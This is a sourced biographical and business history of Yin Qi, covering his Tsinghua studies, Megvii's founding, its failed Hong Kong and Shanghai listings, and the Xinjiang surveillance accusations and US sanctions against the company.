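# Yin Qi: from Tsinghua's Yao Class to Megvii, Qianli Technology and StepFun

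## How did Yin Qi get from Tsinghua to running a start-up?

Yin Qi (印奇, born 1988) is a Chinese technology entrepreneur who became known for face recognition. As of December 2026, he chairs two companies: Qianli Technology, a Shanghai-listed car and assisted-driving firm called Lifan Technology until 2025, and StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large AI models. Before that, he led Megvii for thirteen years. He founded the Beijing computer-vision company in 2011 with his Tsinghua University classmates Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu.

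### Wuhu and the Yao Class

Yin, the son of a teacher and a civil servant, grew up in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Cortese writes in *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus* that he consistently ranked at the top of his class. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), he entered an experimental class for top students at Wuhu No. 1 Middle School in 2003, and Tsinghua admitted him in 2006 to study automation, the engineering of control systems.

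The school and the automation course both come from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article. The digest contains errors, such as dating StepFun's January 2026 funding round a year too early, but the 2006 date has support elsewhere. Qianli applied in 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong, and its draft prospectus is on the website of HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange. According to Yin's biography in the prospectus, he received his bachelor's degree in computer science in July 2010, so a normal four-year course would have begun in 2006.

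The degree came from the Yao Class, officially Tsinghua's Experimental Class of Computer Science. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a theorist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, returned to China in 2004 after a career at American universities and set up the class in 2005. It is a small undergraduate programme, and Yao taught in it himself. Cortese says it admitted the top three engineering students from each province. Mainland China has 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so that would cap a year's intake at 93. Judging by the records of Tang and Yang, results in programming contests probably counted for a good deal too.

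How Yin himself got in is less clear. Cortese writes that the class recruited him at 16, but someone born in 1988 was 17 or 18 in the autumn of 2006. If the automation story is right, he most likely enrolled in that department and then transferred to the class. MIT Technology Review's *Qi Yin*, a short profile for the magazine's list of innovators under 35, calls him an alumnus of the School for the Gifted Young at the University of Science and Technology of China. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the prospectus doesn't mention the school and Megvii's own company description says all three founders graduated from Tsinghua and studied under Yao.

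Several founders of Chinese AI companies studied in the Yao Class, including Lou Tiancheng of the robotaxi firm Pony.ai, although according to Cortese most graduates go on to further degrees or large technology firms and few start companies. The class brought some of the country's best young programmers together for four years, but nothing suggests that it taught them business. In 2011 a computer-vision start-up needed people who could write algorithms that hardly anyone was selling yet, and Yin could find them among his classmates.

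### The internship at Microsoft

In his second year Yin began an internship at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Cortese writes that Yin contributed to projects on face recognition. According to Caixin's digest, he led one, and Microsoft later built the results into Windows and the Xbox games console. MIT Technology Review names the same two products, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because such profiles tend to rely on what the subject or the company tells the writer. The Xbox claim is at least plausible, since Kinect, the camera that Microsoft launched for the console in November 2010, could sign players in by their faces, though this does not prove that the feature used Yin's work.

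His work involved face recognition. To recognise a face, a computer first has to find it. A detector scans the picture at several sizes and marks each patch that looks like a face. The program then locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the patch until these landmarks are in standard positions.

Next, the program encodes the patch as a list of numbers. Around 2010 engineers still designed much of this step by hand, for example by recording the pattern of light and dark around each landmark. In later systems a neural network learns the encoding from very large sets of labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people.

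In the last step, the program compares photographs *a* and *b* by measuring the distance between the lists the encoder *f* made from them, ‖*f(a)* − *f(b)*‖. It reports a match when that distance is below a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false matches between strangers but rejects more people who should be accepted. How much these errors matter depends on the job. A phone checking its owner makes one comparison, while a camera searching for one face in a database of a million people makes a million. If the program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, each of those searches will return about ten wrong names.

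Face comparison fails most easily when the two photographs differ in angle or lighting. A front view and a side view of one person can differ more in their measurements than the front views of two different people. Yin addressed this problem with Xiaoou Tang and Jian Sun in "An Associate-Predict Model for Face Recognition", a paper presented in June 2011 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Their program used a library of photographs showing other people from many angles. Given a front view of one face and a side view of another, it found people in the library who resembled the first face, used their side views to predict how that face would look from the side, and compared the prediction with the second photograph. When the two photographs had similar angles and lighting, it compared them directly.

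The system that Yin published at CVPR was certainly among the best in 2011, and MIT Technology Review calls it the most accurate in the world. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test of whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person, it was right about 90.6% of the time. With an error in about every eleven pairs, it would hardly have been accurate enough for a bank to use to let people into their accounts.

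### Three classmates and a scarecrow

The internship persuaded Yin that face recognition had many uses, and by Cortese's account he approached Tang and Yang about starting a company. They founded Megvii in October 2011 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. The prospectus gives the same month. The founders wanted to make the world a better place, according to The Star's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* (2019).

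Cortese dates Yin's graduation to the summer of 2011, only months before the company started. If the prospectus is right that he graduated in July 2010, fifteen months passed between the degree and the company. The CVPR paper falls in that period, so he may have stayed on at Microsoft, though no firm record of his work that year has turned up.

Yin brought the idea and the experience of face recognition, and he became chief executive. Tang, from Zhejiang province, became chief technology officer. In 2009 he had won the Yao Award, which goes to one student a year, and he spent seven years coaching China's training team for the informatics olympiad, the international programming contest for school pupils. He came to machine learning through social-network data, writing programs that predicted how two users were related from their public activity. He also liked to say that robots would need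 a pair of eyes, which is roughly what the company set out to build.

Yang is the least documented of the three. He led the cloud computing behind Face++, the platform Megvii launched in 2012 to let other companies' software detect and recognise faces, and ran the company's business in personal mobile devices. Cortese credits him with a gold medal at the 2010 informatics olympiad. The medal may well be real, but the year looks wrong, since the contest is for secondary-school pupils and Yang should have been at Tsinghua by then. The same article also puts his home city, Fuzhou, in Zhejiang province instead of Fujian. Like the other accounts, ijiwei (2024), a Chinese technology news site, traces all three founders to the Yao Class.

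Histories of Megvii usually trace the company back to VisionHacker, a Beijing studio whose first app was "Crows Coming", a game for the iPhone and iPad. Players moved their heads from side to side to control a scarecrow, which had to block crows dropping out of the sky onto the crops. The game tracked the player's face with the device's front camera, according to Adweek's *Vision Hacker Uses Front-Facing Camera to Create Kinect-Like Experiences on iOS*.

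A game like this needs only the first part of face recognition, which is finding a face in each frame and following it quickly enough that the scarecrow does not lag. The program does not have to identify the face. That made the task feasible on a phone of the time, and the worst a mistake could do was lose the player a few crops. The game also fits Caixin's digest, in which Yin at first saw consumer entertainment as the market for the technology. Megvii's own account omits the game and lists a face-recognition system as its first commercial AI product. The two accounts are compatible if "commercial" means sold to other businesses.

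Megvii's earliest investor on record is Legend Star Capital, part of the group behind the computer maker Lenovo. Synced's *China's AI Superstar Face++ Finishes Series C Funding Round* (2017) attributes Megvii's "A round" to Legend Star. Start-ups often raise a smaller sum from friends or individual backers before an A round, so Legend Star may not have been the first investor.

### Columbia, 2011 to 2013

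Yin, the company's chief executive, left for New York soon after founding it. Accounts of what he did at Columbia University differ but are mostly compatible. According to Caixin's digest, he started a doctorate on 3D cameras in 2011 and broke it off in 2013. MIT Technology Review describes a doctorate in the design of visual sensors that also ended in 2013. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, credits him with a computer science degree from Columbia, which the prospectus specifies as a master's in computer science (intelligent sensing), dated May 2013.

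According to Cortese, Yin went to Columbia for a doctorate but stopped after completing a master's. American universities commonly award a master's degree to doctoral students partway through, so the differing accounts of his degree may all be correct. The prospectus is the most trustworthy source for the degree he finally received because, even in draft, it is a formal disclosure to investors.

It is unclear when Yin began his studies abroad. Caixin's digest gives 2011, but Cortese writes that he left soon after the company began and stayed little more than a year, which would fit a start in early 2012 better than one in September 2011. The prospectus doesn't give a start date for his studies. It lists him as Megvii's chief executive without a break from October 2011, so he held the post for a year or more while studying abroad. Tang and Yang presumably did most of the daily work in Beijing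 during that time. According to Caixin's digest, Yin became full-time chief executive only in 2013.

He chose sensors because his training was in software and he wanted to understand hardware. An ordinary camera records colour and brightness, and a 3D camera also measures distance. The first Kinect, for example, projected a pattern of infrared dots into the room and calculated depth from how the pattern shifted on nearer and farther surfaces. Depth helps with face recognition because the shape of a nose or an eye socket stays the same when the lighting changes, and because depth data can distinguish a flat printed photograph from a real face. A company that writes only the software has to work with the images from other companies' cameras. According to Caixin's digest, Yin had concluded that a vision business would need to develop hardware and software together.

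Yin said he had gone to the United States to learn what he needed to build a better business, Cortese reports, and returned because he felt he had learned it and missed the pace of the technology industry in Beijing. According to MIT Technology Review, however, he gave up his doctorate in 2013 to co-found Megvii. By then the company was well over a year old, having started without him on site, and Face++ was already running. Neural networks had just begun to overtake the hand-designed methods of his time at Microsoft. "Our timing was impeccable, we were very lucky," he told the magazine.

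## How did Megvii grow under Yin, and why did it never list its shares?

Yin built Megvii by selling image-recognition technology to customers with ever larger budgets. He began with app makers, then moved on to banks and phone manufacturers, and by 2019 the company earned most of its revenue from projects for cities. Megvii grew quickly but spent more cash than it brought in, so it depended on outside investors. Such investors normally get their money back through a stock-market listing. Megvii tried to list in Hong Kong and then in Shanghai, and failed both times.

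### From photo apps to city cameras

Apps began using Face++ in 2012, sending pictures to Megvii's servers for analysis. According to Caixin, early customers included Meitu, a photo-editing app, and Jiayuan, a dating site that used the service to verify its members' identities. The business was small, with revenue of 67.8 million yuan, just under $10 million, in 2016 (Zhou, 2019, *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange*).

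Financial companies had more reason to pay. A bank that opens accounts online has to check that the person holding the phone is the person on the identity card. Megvii sold such checks to China Merchants Bank and to Alipay, the payment service run by Alibaba's affiliate Ant. In 2015 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, demonstrated "smile to pay" at the CeBIT trade fair in Hanover, using Megvii's technology to approve a payment with his face. The demonstration made Megvii famous, but its sales to Ant's companies later fell, from 25.66 million yuan in 2018 to 22,200 yuan in 2020, according to TMTPost's *旷视科技就这么没了* (roughly, "And just like that, Megvii was gone"), a contributed column from July 2026.

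CITIC Securities sponsored Megvii's application to list in Shanghai, and its recommendation letter, *关于Megvii Technology Limited（旷视科技有限公司）首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2021), describes the later products most fully. Phone makers began using Megvii's face unlock on Android handsets in 2017. Customers included Vivo and Xiaomi, which also bought Megvii's software for improving photographs. By early 2021 Megvii's software was on hundreds of millions of phones.

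The city business began in 2015 with the MegEye C1, a camera that analysed its own pictures. Megvii later added servers and an operating system for managing a city's cameras and sensors. Customers used these products for public security, traffic and running office parks. In the first half of 2019, this business supplied 73% of revenue, according to BloombergQuint's *Alibaba-Backed Startup Tests Investors’ Appetite for AI Security in Hong Kong*. By then Megvii had 339 corporate clients in 112 Chinese cities. An industry expert quoted in Caixin's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) said that most were system integrators, contractors that build whole installations for buyers such as government agencies.

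Megvii entered its third line of business, warehouse robots, in 2017. AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO* reports that the company's control software, Hetu, managed more than 500 robots in warehouses of Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site. Assisted driving came last, in 2021 according to ijiwei, which reports that the unit had several hundred staff by August 2023.

### Why Yin added hardware

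Yin had decided while at Columbia that software alone would not be enough, and Megvii's customers gave him a commercial reason to sell hardware too. According to Caixin's digest, he said in 2023 that he had realized only high-return industries could support face recognition. A photo app's developer can buy an algorithm and do the rest itself, but a city or a warehouse operator mostly wants a working system that includes cameras, computers and software. Building the camera also let Megvii's engineers design the sensor and the algorithm for each other.

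Growing this way was expensive. Megvii's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 62% in 2018 to 43% in 2019. CITIC Securities attributed such swings to several factors, including the product mix and the cost of purchased materials and services. Inventory rose from 208 million yuan at the end of 2018 to 794 million in September 2020. Customers also owed Megvii 765 million yuan at that point, more than its sales over the previous nine months.

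### The investors

Megvii raised money in nine rounds before it filed in Hong Kong. The three largest known rounds were these:

| Date | Sum | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $100 million | unclear | about $1 billion by mid-2017 |
| 2017 | $460 million | Chinese state-backed investors | unclear |
| May 2019 | $750 million | Bank of China, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Macquarie | over $4 billion |

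The 2019 sum comes from KrASIA's *China's largest facial recognition developer Megvii files for HK IPO*. Caixin gave $590 million for what seems to be the same round. Accounts of the Series A also differ. AVCJ reports that the venture firm Sinovation led it, while Synced credited it to Legend Star. Start-ups use labels like "Series A" loosely, and both firms probably invested early.

Estimates of the total vary even more. Sun puts it at close to 10 billion yuan. A TMTPost column puts it at nearly 14 billion, although by the same column's count Megvii's own disclosures total only 7.46 billion. The three rounds in the table add up to about 9 billion yuan at the exchange rates of the time, so Sun's figure looks more likely.

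By the time Megvii tried to list, Ant held 15.08% of the company and Alibaba 14.33%. Yin, Tang and Yang together owned 16.8%, but their Class A shares carried ten votes each on most questions, while everyone else's carried one. If the founders held all the Class A shares and nothing else, they had about two-thirds of the votes on those questions. Investors could not easily outvote Yin unless Tang and Yang sided with them.

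### Revenue and losses

The Hong Kong filing showed a company growing very fast. Revenue for the first half of 2019 reached 949 million yuan, up 210% on a year earlier, according to Caixin's *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO* (2019). Megvii reported a net loss of 5.2 billion yuan for those six months, yet also an "adjusted" profit of 32.7 million. The accounts it prepared for Shanghai, here in millions of yuan, were less flattering:

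| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Net loss without the preferred-share charge | Cash used in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 304 | 775 | 200 | 168 |
| 2018 | 854 | 2,800 | 532 | 747 |
| 2019 | 1,260 | 6,639 | 1,262 | 1,591 |
| January–September 2020 | 716 | 2,846 | 915 | 818 |

Most of the net loss was an accounting charge. Megvii's investors held preferred shares that they could ask the company to buy back under certain conditions, so Megvii recorded the shares as a debt and revalued them at each reporting date. When the company's valuation rose, the debt grew, and Megvii booked the increase as a loss. For example, if an investor paid 100 million yuan for preferred shares and their value then doubled to 200 million, the company would book a loss of 100 million without paying out any cash.

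In the first nine months of 2020, this charge came to 1.93 billion yuan, about two-thirds of the reported loss of 2.85 billion. In 2019 it made up 81% of the loss. Even without the charge, Megvii lost about 1.28 yuan for every yuan of sales in the first nine months of 2020. The largest reason was research, spending on which equaled 82% of revenue in 2019.

Megvii's 2018 revenue was 1,427 million yuan in its Hong Kong filing but 854 million in its Shanghai one. A gap this large suggests that the company changed how or when it counted sales. The 210% growth rate comes from the Hong Kong accounts. In the Shanghai accounts, revenue grew by 47% in 2019. The China Securities Journal article *科创板AI后备军团蓄势待发* (杨, 2021) gives 2020 revenue of 1,391 million yuan, a rise of only 10%.

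Some press figures are also wrong. Caixin's *Megvii Says STAR Market Listing on Track as IPO Review Begins* (2021) reported that revenue fell 43% in the first nine months of 2020, but it compared those nine months with all of 2019, when revenue was 1.26 billion yuan. It made the same mistake with the losses. Sun's revenue figures for 2018 to 2020 are ten times too high.

### Hong Kong, August 2019 to February 2020

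Megvii first planned to list in the United States but gave up as the trade war worsened, a source close to its managers told Caixin. It filed in Hong Kong instead on 25 August 2019. Protests there had gone on for almost three months, the Hang Seng index was at a seven-month low, and Alibaba had reportedly just postponed its own listing in the city. One analyst told Caixin it was hard to understand why Megvii would pursue the listing at such a time.

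On 9 October the US Commerce Department put Megvii on the Entity List, citing conduct contrary to American foreign-policy interests. AAStocks' *《新股消息》传人脸识别AI独角兽旷视科技研押後港IPO*, relaying a Bloomberg report from November, said the company was discussing a delay to its Hong Kong listing with its advisers. It said even a valuation of $3.5 billion looked difficult to achieve, compared with $4 billion in the last funding round. Megvii still planned to go before the exchange's listing committee that month.

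Megvii reportedly passed that hearing in early 2020 and expected to raise between $500 million and $1 billion by selling shares after the Lunar New Year holiday. Then the coronavirus outbreak forced a postponement, according to AAStocks' *《新股消息》上市申請失效 曠視科技:仍在按部就班推進*. The application lapsed in late February, six months after the filing. Megvii said it was preparing new material and would apply again, but it never did. The Standard reported that by the middle of the year, the company was denying reports that it had abandoned Hong Kong but confirming that it was considering Shanghai.

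### Shanghai, March 2021 to late 2024

The STAR Market, which had opened in 2019, accepted unprofitable companies. Megvii applied on 12 March 2021 to raise about 6 billion yuan ($925 million) for research, robots, sensors and a new research centre in Beijing. Because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, it planned to sell Chinese depositary receipts, which trade in Shanghai and represent shares in a foreign company.

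For a STAR listing, the exchange must first approve the company, and then the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, must register the offering. Megvii answered two rounds of questions, and the exchange's committee approved the company in September 2021.

Megvii never received registration. The process stopped in March 2023 and restarted that summer after Megvii updated its accounts, according to Gao's *Alibaba-Backed AI startup Megvii revives IPO plans in Shanghai after setbacks*. On 12 November 2024 Sun wrote that Megvii had reportedly begun to withdraw. Caixin's digest and TMTPost both date the withdrawal to November, 38 months after the committee's approval, while DIGITIMES's *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market* reported it in early December. Megvii most likely asked to withdraw in November, and the news spread a little later.

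### Which explanation fits?

If the reports of the hearing are right, the committee approved Megvii's Hong Kong listing after the United States had put the company on its Entity List, and the pandemic stopped the share sale in February 2020. That sequence does not quite support the usual explanation, that American sanctions were responsible, or Caixin's digest, which blames the Entity List for the listing's collapse. The sanctions did contribute to Megvii losing its place in the queue in late 2019, and they reduced what buyers were likely to pay. That may be why Megvii did not simply refile when markets recovered.

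The sanctions explain much less about Megvii's failure to list in Shanghai. Megvii had been on the blacklist for almost two years when the exchange approved its application. CITIC Securities wrote that the restrictions had done the business no major harm, though as the sponsor it had an incentive to say so. SenseTime, a larger rival blacklisted on the same day, listed in Hong Kong in December 2021.

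The STAR Market was meant partly for companies like Megvii. CloudWalk, a smaller face-recognition company that was also losing money and under US sanctions, listed there in May 2022, so losses alone do not explain why Megvii never listed. But the losses made delay risky. Megvii used about a billion yuan of cash in its operations in 2020. Its preferred shareholders had agreed to convert to ordinary shares if the listing went through, but CITIC Securities warned that they might demand their money back if it failed.

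Meanwhile, market conditions worsened for Megvii. SenseTime was worth about HK$130 billion on its first day of trading and HK$55 billion by late 2024, according to ijiwei. Yitu, another of the four big Chinese computer-vision companies, had withdrawn its own listing application. A person close to SenseTime told ijiwei that little money was left in city security, which had supplied most of Megvii's revenue in 2019. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, investors turned to large language models. TMTPost argues that the pending application made things worse, because Megvii could neither raise new money nor change its business while it waited. This is plausible but probably overstated, since Megvii's driving unit was hiring throughout.

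The last explanation is Yin's move to Lifan, the carmaker whose board elected him chairman on 11 November 2024. Sun reports that Shanghai Stock Exchange rules barred him from chairing both companies. Whatever the exact rule, chairing Lifan was hard to combine with listing Megvii. The conditions for a STAR listing include stable management and control over the previous two years, and Yin had promised not to give up control of Megvii for three years after it listed. But the application had already been with the regulator for more than three years when he took the Lifan job, so his move explains only why Megvii withdrew that month rather than the next year.

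The delay in registration did the most damage to Megvii's attempt to list in Shanghai, but its cause is unclear. No public explanation from the regulator has turned up. TMTPost mentions that officials repeatedly asked about Megvii's dealings with Ant and Alibaba, which were both shareholders and customers, though by 2020 the sales to Ant were tiny.

### Who left, and who runs Megvii now

Shortly before Yin became Lifan's chairman, Megvii replaced him with Tang as its legal representative, the person who legally signs for a Chinese company. It is less clear whether Yin gave up every post. Sun and ijiwei were still calling him chief executive that autumn, while Caixin's digest says he stepped down in November and calls him Megvii's former chairman. He most likely holds no executive job there now. He still had a financial interest in January 2025, when he, Tang and Yang pledged all their Megvii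 shares to a Chongqing government-backed industrial fund. Pledged shares are collateral, and the owner keeps them unless the fund enforces its claim, although TMTPost calls the pledge a farewell.

Tang also left. He was a director in 2021 and became legal representative in 2024, so Caixin's digest must be wrong to date his departure to 2019. In July 2024 he spun off Megvii's warehouse-robot business as Atomix, a company with annual revenue of nearly a billion yuan. In March 2025 he founded Dexmal, which develops AI for robots, and in June 2026 Dexmal bought Atomix. Despite its experience with Megvii, Alibaba invested in Dexmal too. TMTPost gives different accounts of Yang in three passages, describing him as fading from public view, joining Yin's driving business and working on warehouse automation. Several of Megvii's technical executives went to Moonshot AI, a developer of large language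 models.

TMTPost's column describes a nearly deserted former headquarters in the summer of 2026 but gives no evidence that Megvii has closed, so "gone" is best read as meaning that the company is no longer important. It is unclear who runs Megvii in 2026. The column doesn't name a current head, and Tang, the last person known to have taken over a formal role from Yin, now runs Dexmal.

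## What did Yin say about responsible AI while Megvii was accused over surveillance?

Yin answered criticism of face recognition mostly in general terms. He told investors in 2019 that an AI company was responsible for what its technology did, and he told a conference in 2020 that unresolved ethical and legal problems could ruin such a company. He said far less about the specific accusations against Megvii, and company spokespeople dealt with nearly all of them. Most of the accusations concerned Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the government had been detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale since late 2016.

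### The police app

Human Rights Watch made the first detailed accusation on 2 May 2019, in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The group had obtained a phone app that police in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a mass-surveillance system, and had hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to analyse its code. Officers entered people's personal details into the app, including the colour of their cars. The platform then directed officers to investigate people it had flagged, for example for using a phone registered to someone else or an unusual amount of electricity. Some of these people were sent to political education camps.

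Cure53 found Face++ in the app's code. Human Rights Watch first wrote that the app used it to check whether a person's face matched the photograph on their identity card. Megvii had told the group the day before publication that it had no relationship with the platform, and the report included that denial. On 27 May Megvii wrote again, saying its access logs showed that nobody had actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code, which was in the login function, did not work. It corrected the report and removed the company's name from its recommendations.

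According to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*, Megvii said it had no idea why its code was in the app. That is believable because Face++ was open to outside developers, so the app's maker, a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor, could have added the code without Megvii's help. The correction removes the claim that Megvii's technology matched faces in the November 2017 version that Cure53 examined. It doesn't cover Megvii's other business in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch maintained that its recommendations applied to any company selling public-security technology there.

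### Six principles and a letter to investors

On 8 July 2019, about two months after the report, Megvii (2019) published six principles for its use of AI. Under "integrity", it promised to follow accepted ethical principles and the law, and not to turn its technology into weapons. The "human oversight" principle was that people should be able to supervise an AI system's decisions and intervene. The other four were thorough testing, less bias, systems that outsiders could audit, and strict protection of personal information.

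The principles don't mention police customers or rule out sorting people by ethnicity. Under the fairness principle, developers should reduce bias and make AI products available to everyone regardless of race, but a product could meet both conditions and still label faces by race.

The Hong Kong prospectus, filed on 25 August, had a separate section on ethics. By then there were eight principles, according to Dai in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. Megvii said it had set up an AI ethics committee, which would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. It said it had also set up a confidential channel for employees to report wrongdoing to the committee. Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests* quotes a condition in the filing that customers promise not to use the technology for "illegal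 or inappropriate purposes, including infringement of human rights".

In a letter to investors in the same prospectus, Yin himself wrote that the ethical debates about AI were not unique to China or to Megvii, and that the company had to make sure "our technology is engineering good in the world". He said Megvii looked for solutions that respected people's dignity and privacy. "These are real policies, not mere words," he added, though he conceded that these were early days and that challenges remained.

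The ethics committee is weak evidence for that claim. The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, as a member. In 2020 Lagarrigue told IPVM, a publication that covers the video-surveillance industry, that he had never joined. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), he was invited in mid-2019 and declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". If he is right, Megvii told investors about the committee and named a member before it had been assembled. Neither IPVM nor Quartz mentions any decision the committee later made, and its duty to brief the board is much weaker than a power to stop a sale.

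### The Entity List

On 7 October 2019, the US government announced that it was adding Megvii, seven other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang to the Entity List. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), took effect two days later. It accused the police bodies of acting against US foreign-policy interests and the companies of "enabling" such acts. It stated that all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Muslim minorities.

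The legal standard for a listing is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. They may have had such facts about Megvii, but the published rule doesn't include them. It gives the same reason for all eight companies and doesn't describe any sale, contract or product of Megvii's. The listing is therefore evidence of what the US government had concluded, but outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion.

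For Megvii, the rule meant that suppliers needed a licence to sell it anything covered by US export controls. Officials would refuse by default, except for a few categories such as protection against chemical and biological agents. The rule also covered resale within China when Megvii was the end user, so it couldn't legally avoid the rule by buying through a Chinese dealer. The committee of government departments that runs the list adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them.

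Megvii replied that there were "no grounds" for the decision, which it blamed on a misunderstanding of the company and its technology. It told Elegant (2019), in *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist*, that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. That 1% would be about 14 million yuan, or roughly $2 million, based on the revenue in its Hong Kong filing. The figures show that the region mattered little to Megvii's finances, but they also confirm that the company had worked there during the crackdown. They don't show what the projects did.

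Yin addressed the decision in a letter to staff on 14 October. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Megvii's shareholder Alibaba, obtained a copy. In the passages quoted in Feng and Dai's *Megvii CEO says US ban will hit its supply of servers*, Yin was mainly concerned with supplies. He wrote that Megvii could no longer directly buy American servers or graphics processors, the chips used to train and run neural networks, but was "well-equipped for the fight". He criticised Chinese technology companies rather than the United States, writing that they had enjoyed the fruits of American innovation for four decades, neglected basic research and been "besotted by an illusory cyber prosperity".

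According to the South China Morning Post's *AI firm Megvii still planning an IPO after being blacklisted* (2019), Yin called the human rights allegations "ungrounded" and told staff that Megvii and its lawyers were negotiating with the Commerce Department. He thought the ban might be lifted soon but expected a long technology war, which made rebuilding the supply chain unavoidable. Megvii had been preparing for shortages since May.

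The preparation may help explain why Megvii later played down the damage. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *China AI start-up Megvii pushes ahead with IPO despite US blacklisting* reported that the company had lost access to Nvidia chips key to its business. Two years later Megvii said in its Shanghai prospectus, in much the same way as CITIC Securities, that the US measures would not materially affect it, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*.

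### "Time bombs"

Megvii announced an AI governance research institute on 8 January 2020. The institute opened with a review of ten controversies from around the world, including self-driving car accidents, AI-written fake news and China's first lawsuit over face recognition (Finet, 2020). Its stated purpose was to study the problems behind such cases and encourage constructive public discussion. The announcement gave it no authority over Megvii's products.

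Yin spoke about governance at more length that July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), he said that AI kept colliding with ethics and law, and that a company could be destroyed if it failed to clear away these "time bombs". He also said Megvii had been the first Chinese AI company to set up a governance committee, in July 2019. That date is hard to reconcile with Lagarrigue's account, unless Yin meant the month the company decided to create the committee.

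Yin also said in the speech that when Megvii began selling face recognition to financial companies five years earlier, there were no industry standards or laws to follow, so it developed the technology and worked out the rules at the same time. Now that people were using their faces to pay and to prove who they were, he thought the social and legal questions needed more attention. He considered the most important question to be who holds the rights to data made from a person's face, which affected contracts and product design as well as the courts.

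Yin wanted the state to do more, at least on data. He argued that no single company or industry had enough data to solve AI's central problems, and that exchanging and pricing data would require national standards. At the same conference, the internet company Tencent published a white paper warning that early or excessive regulation could weaken China's competitiveness. Yin sounded more open to regulation, though the rules he asked for would also have given companies like Megvii more data. In the magazine's account, he talked about portrait rights and commercial disputes but not about police use of face recognition.

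### The Uyghur alert

The most damaging evidence about Megvii's own products appeared in December 2020. IPVM had found a confidential Huawei document, dated 8 January 2018, on the company's public European website. It recorded a joint test in which Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform and Megvii supplied the face-recognition software. The software passed tests of a "Uyghur alert", listed as one of its "basic functions", and of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity. Harwell and Dou (2020) reported the find in the Washington Post, which had worked with IPVM.

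A program of this kind labels each face by traits such as age group or ethnicity, rather than matching two photographs, and the system alerts the operator whenever a chosen label comes up. It needs no list of suspects, so it can flag every passer-by it labels as Uyghur. Engineers usually train such a program on photographs already sorted by ethnicity, so the function was probably not an accident.

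Huawei did not dispute the document. It described the work as "simply a test" that had seen no real-world use, and deleted the document from the website. Megvii told IPVM that its "solutions are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups," but would not discuss the document on the record. The statement might have been true of Megvii's products in 2020 if the company had removed the function by then, but it doesn't fit the software Huawei tested in 2018. Megvii's own accountability principle also called for the company to acknowledge harmful effects promptly once someone had identified them, and declining to discuss the test falls well short of that.

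The document doesn't name a buyer or an installation site. There was demand for such systems, though. Healy (2021), in a submission to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, said that government tenders specifically requiring Uyghur face detection were commonplace. IPVM had identified a dozen police departments using the technology, and noted that the New York Times had named Megvii among its suppliers in April 2019. None of this proves that a police force ever used Megvii's version. The US State Department later cited the press reports on the test in a human rights report, which gave them more weight but added no new evidence.

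### Later US lists

In December 2021 the US Treasury put Megvii on a list that bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies, again over surveillance. Megvii called the decision "groundless" and said its daily operations would not suffer, according to Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is ‘Groundless,’ Won’t Affect Operations*. Megvii was probably right about its operations, because the ban applies to publicly traded securities and it had none. The ban would have mattered mainly if the Shanghai listing had gone through.

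The Defense Department added Megvii to its separate list of Chinese military companies in January 2024 and removed it a year later. That list concerns links to China's armed forces, so neither decision is much evidence for or against the accusations about Xinjiang.

### Could the principles bind a police supplier?

They could bind some customers, because Face++ runs on Megvii's servers, where Megvii can see which accounts are active and close them. Megvii used its server logs to defend itself in May 2019. But when a police force runs software on its own equipment, the supplier may never learn whom the police are looking for. Megvii also sold most of its city systems through contractors, which put it one step further from the user. It therefore had the least control in this business, which supplied most of its revenue.

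The promise customers had to make was unlikely to help much. Human Rights Watch argued that many of the surveillance practices in Xinjiang appeared to break Chinese law, but that China had no independent courts to hold the authorities or their suppliers to account. A contractor was also very unlikely to sue a public security bureau over human rights. Human oversight did not offer much protection either. On the Xinjiang platform, a computer flagged people and an officer decided what to do with them, so a human was involved at every important stage.

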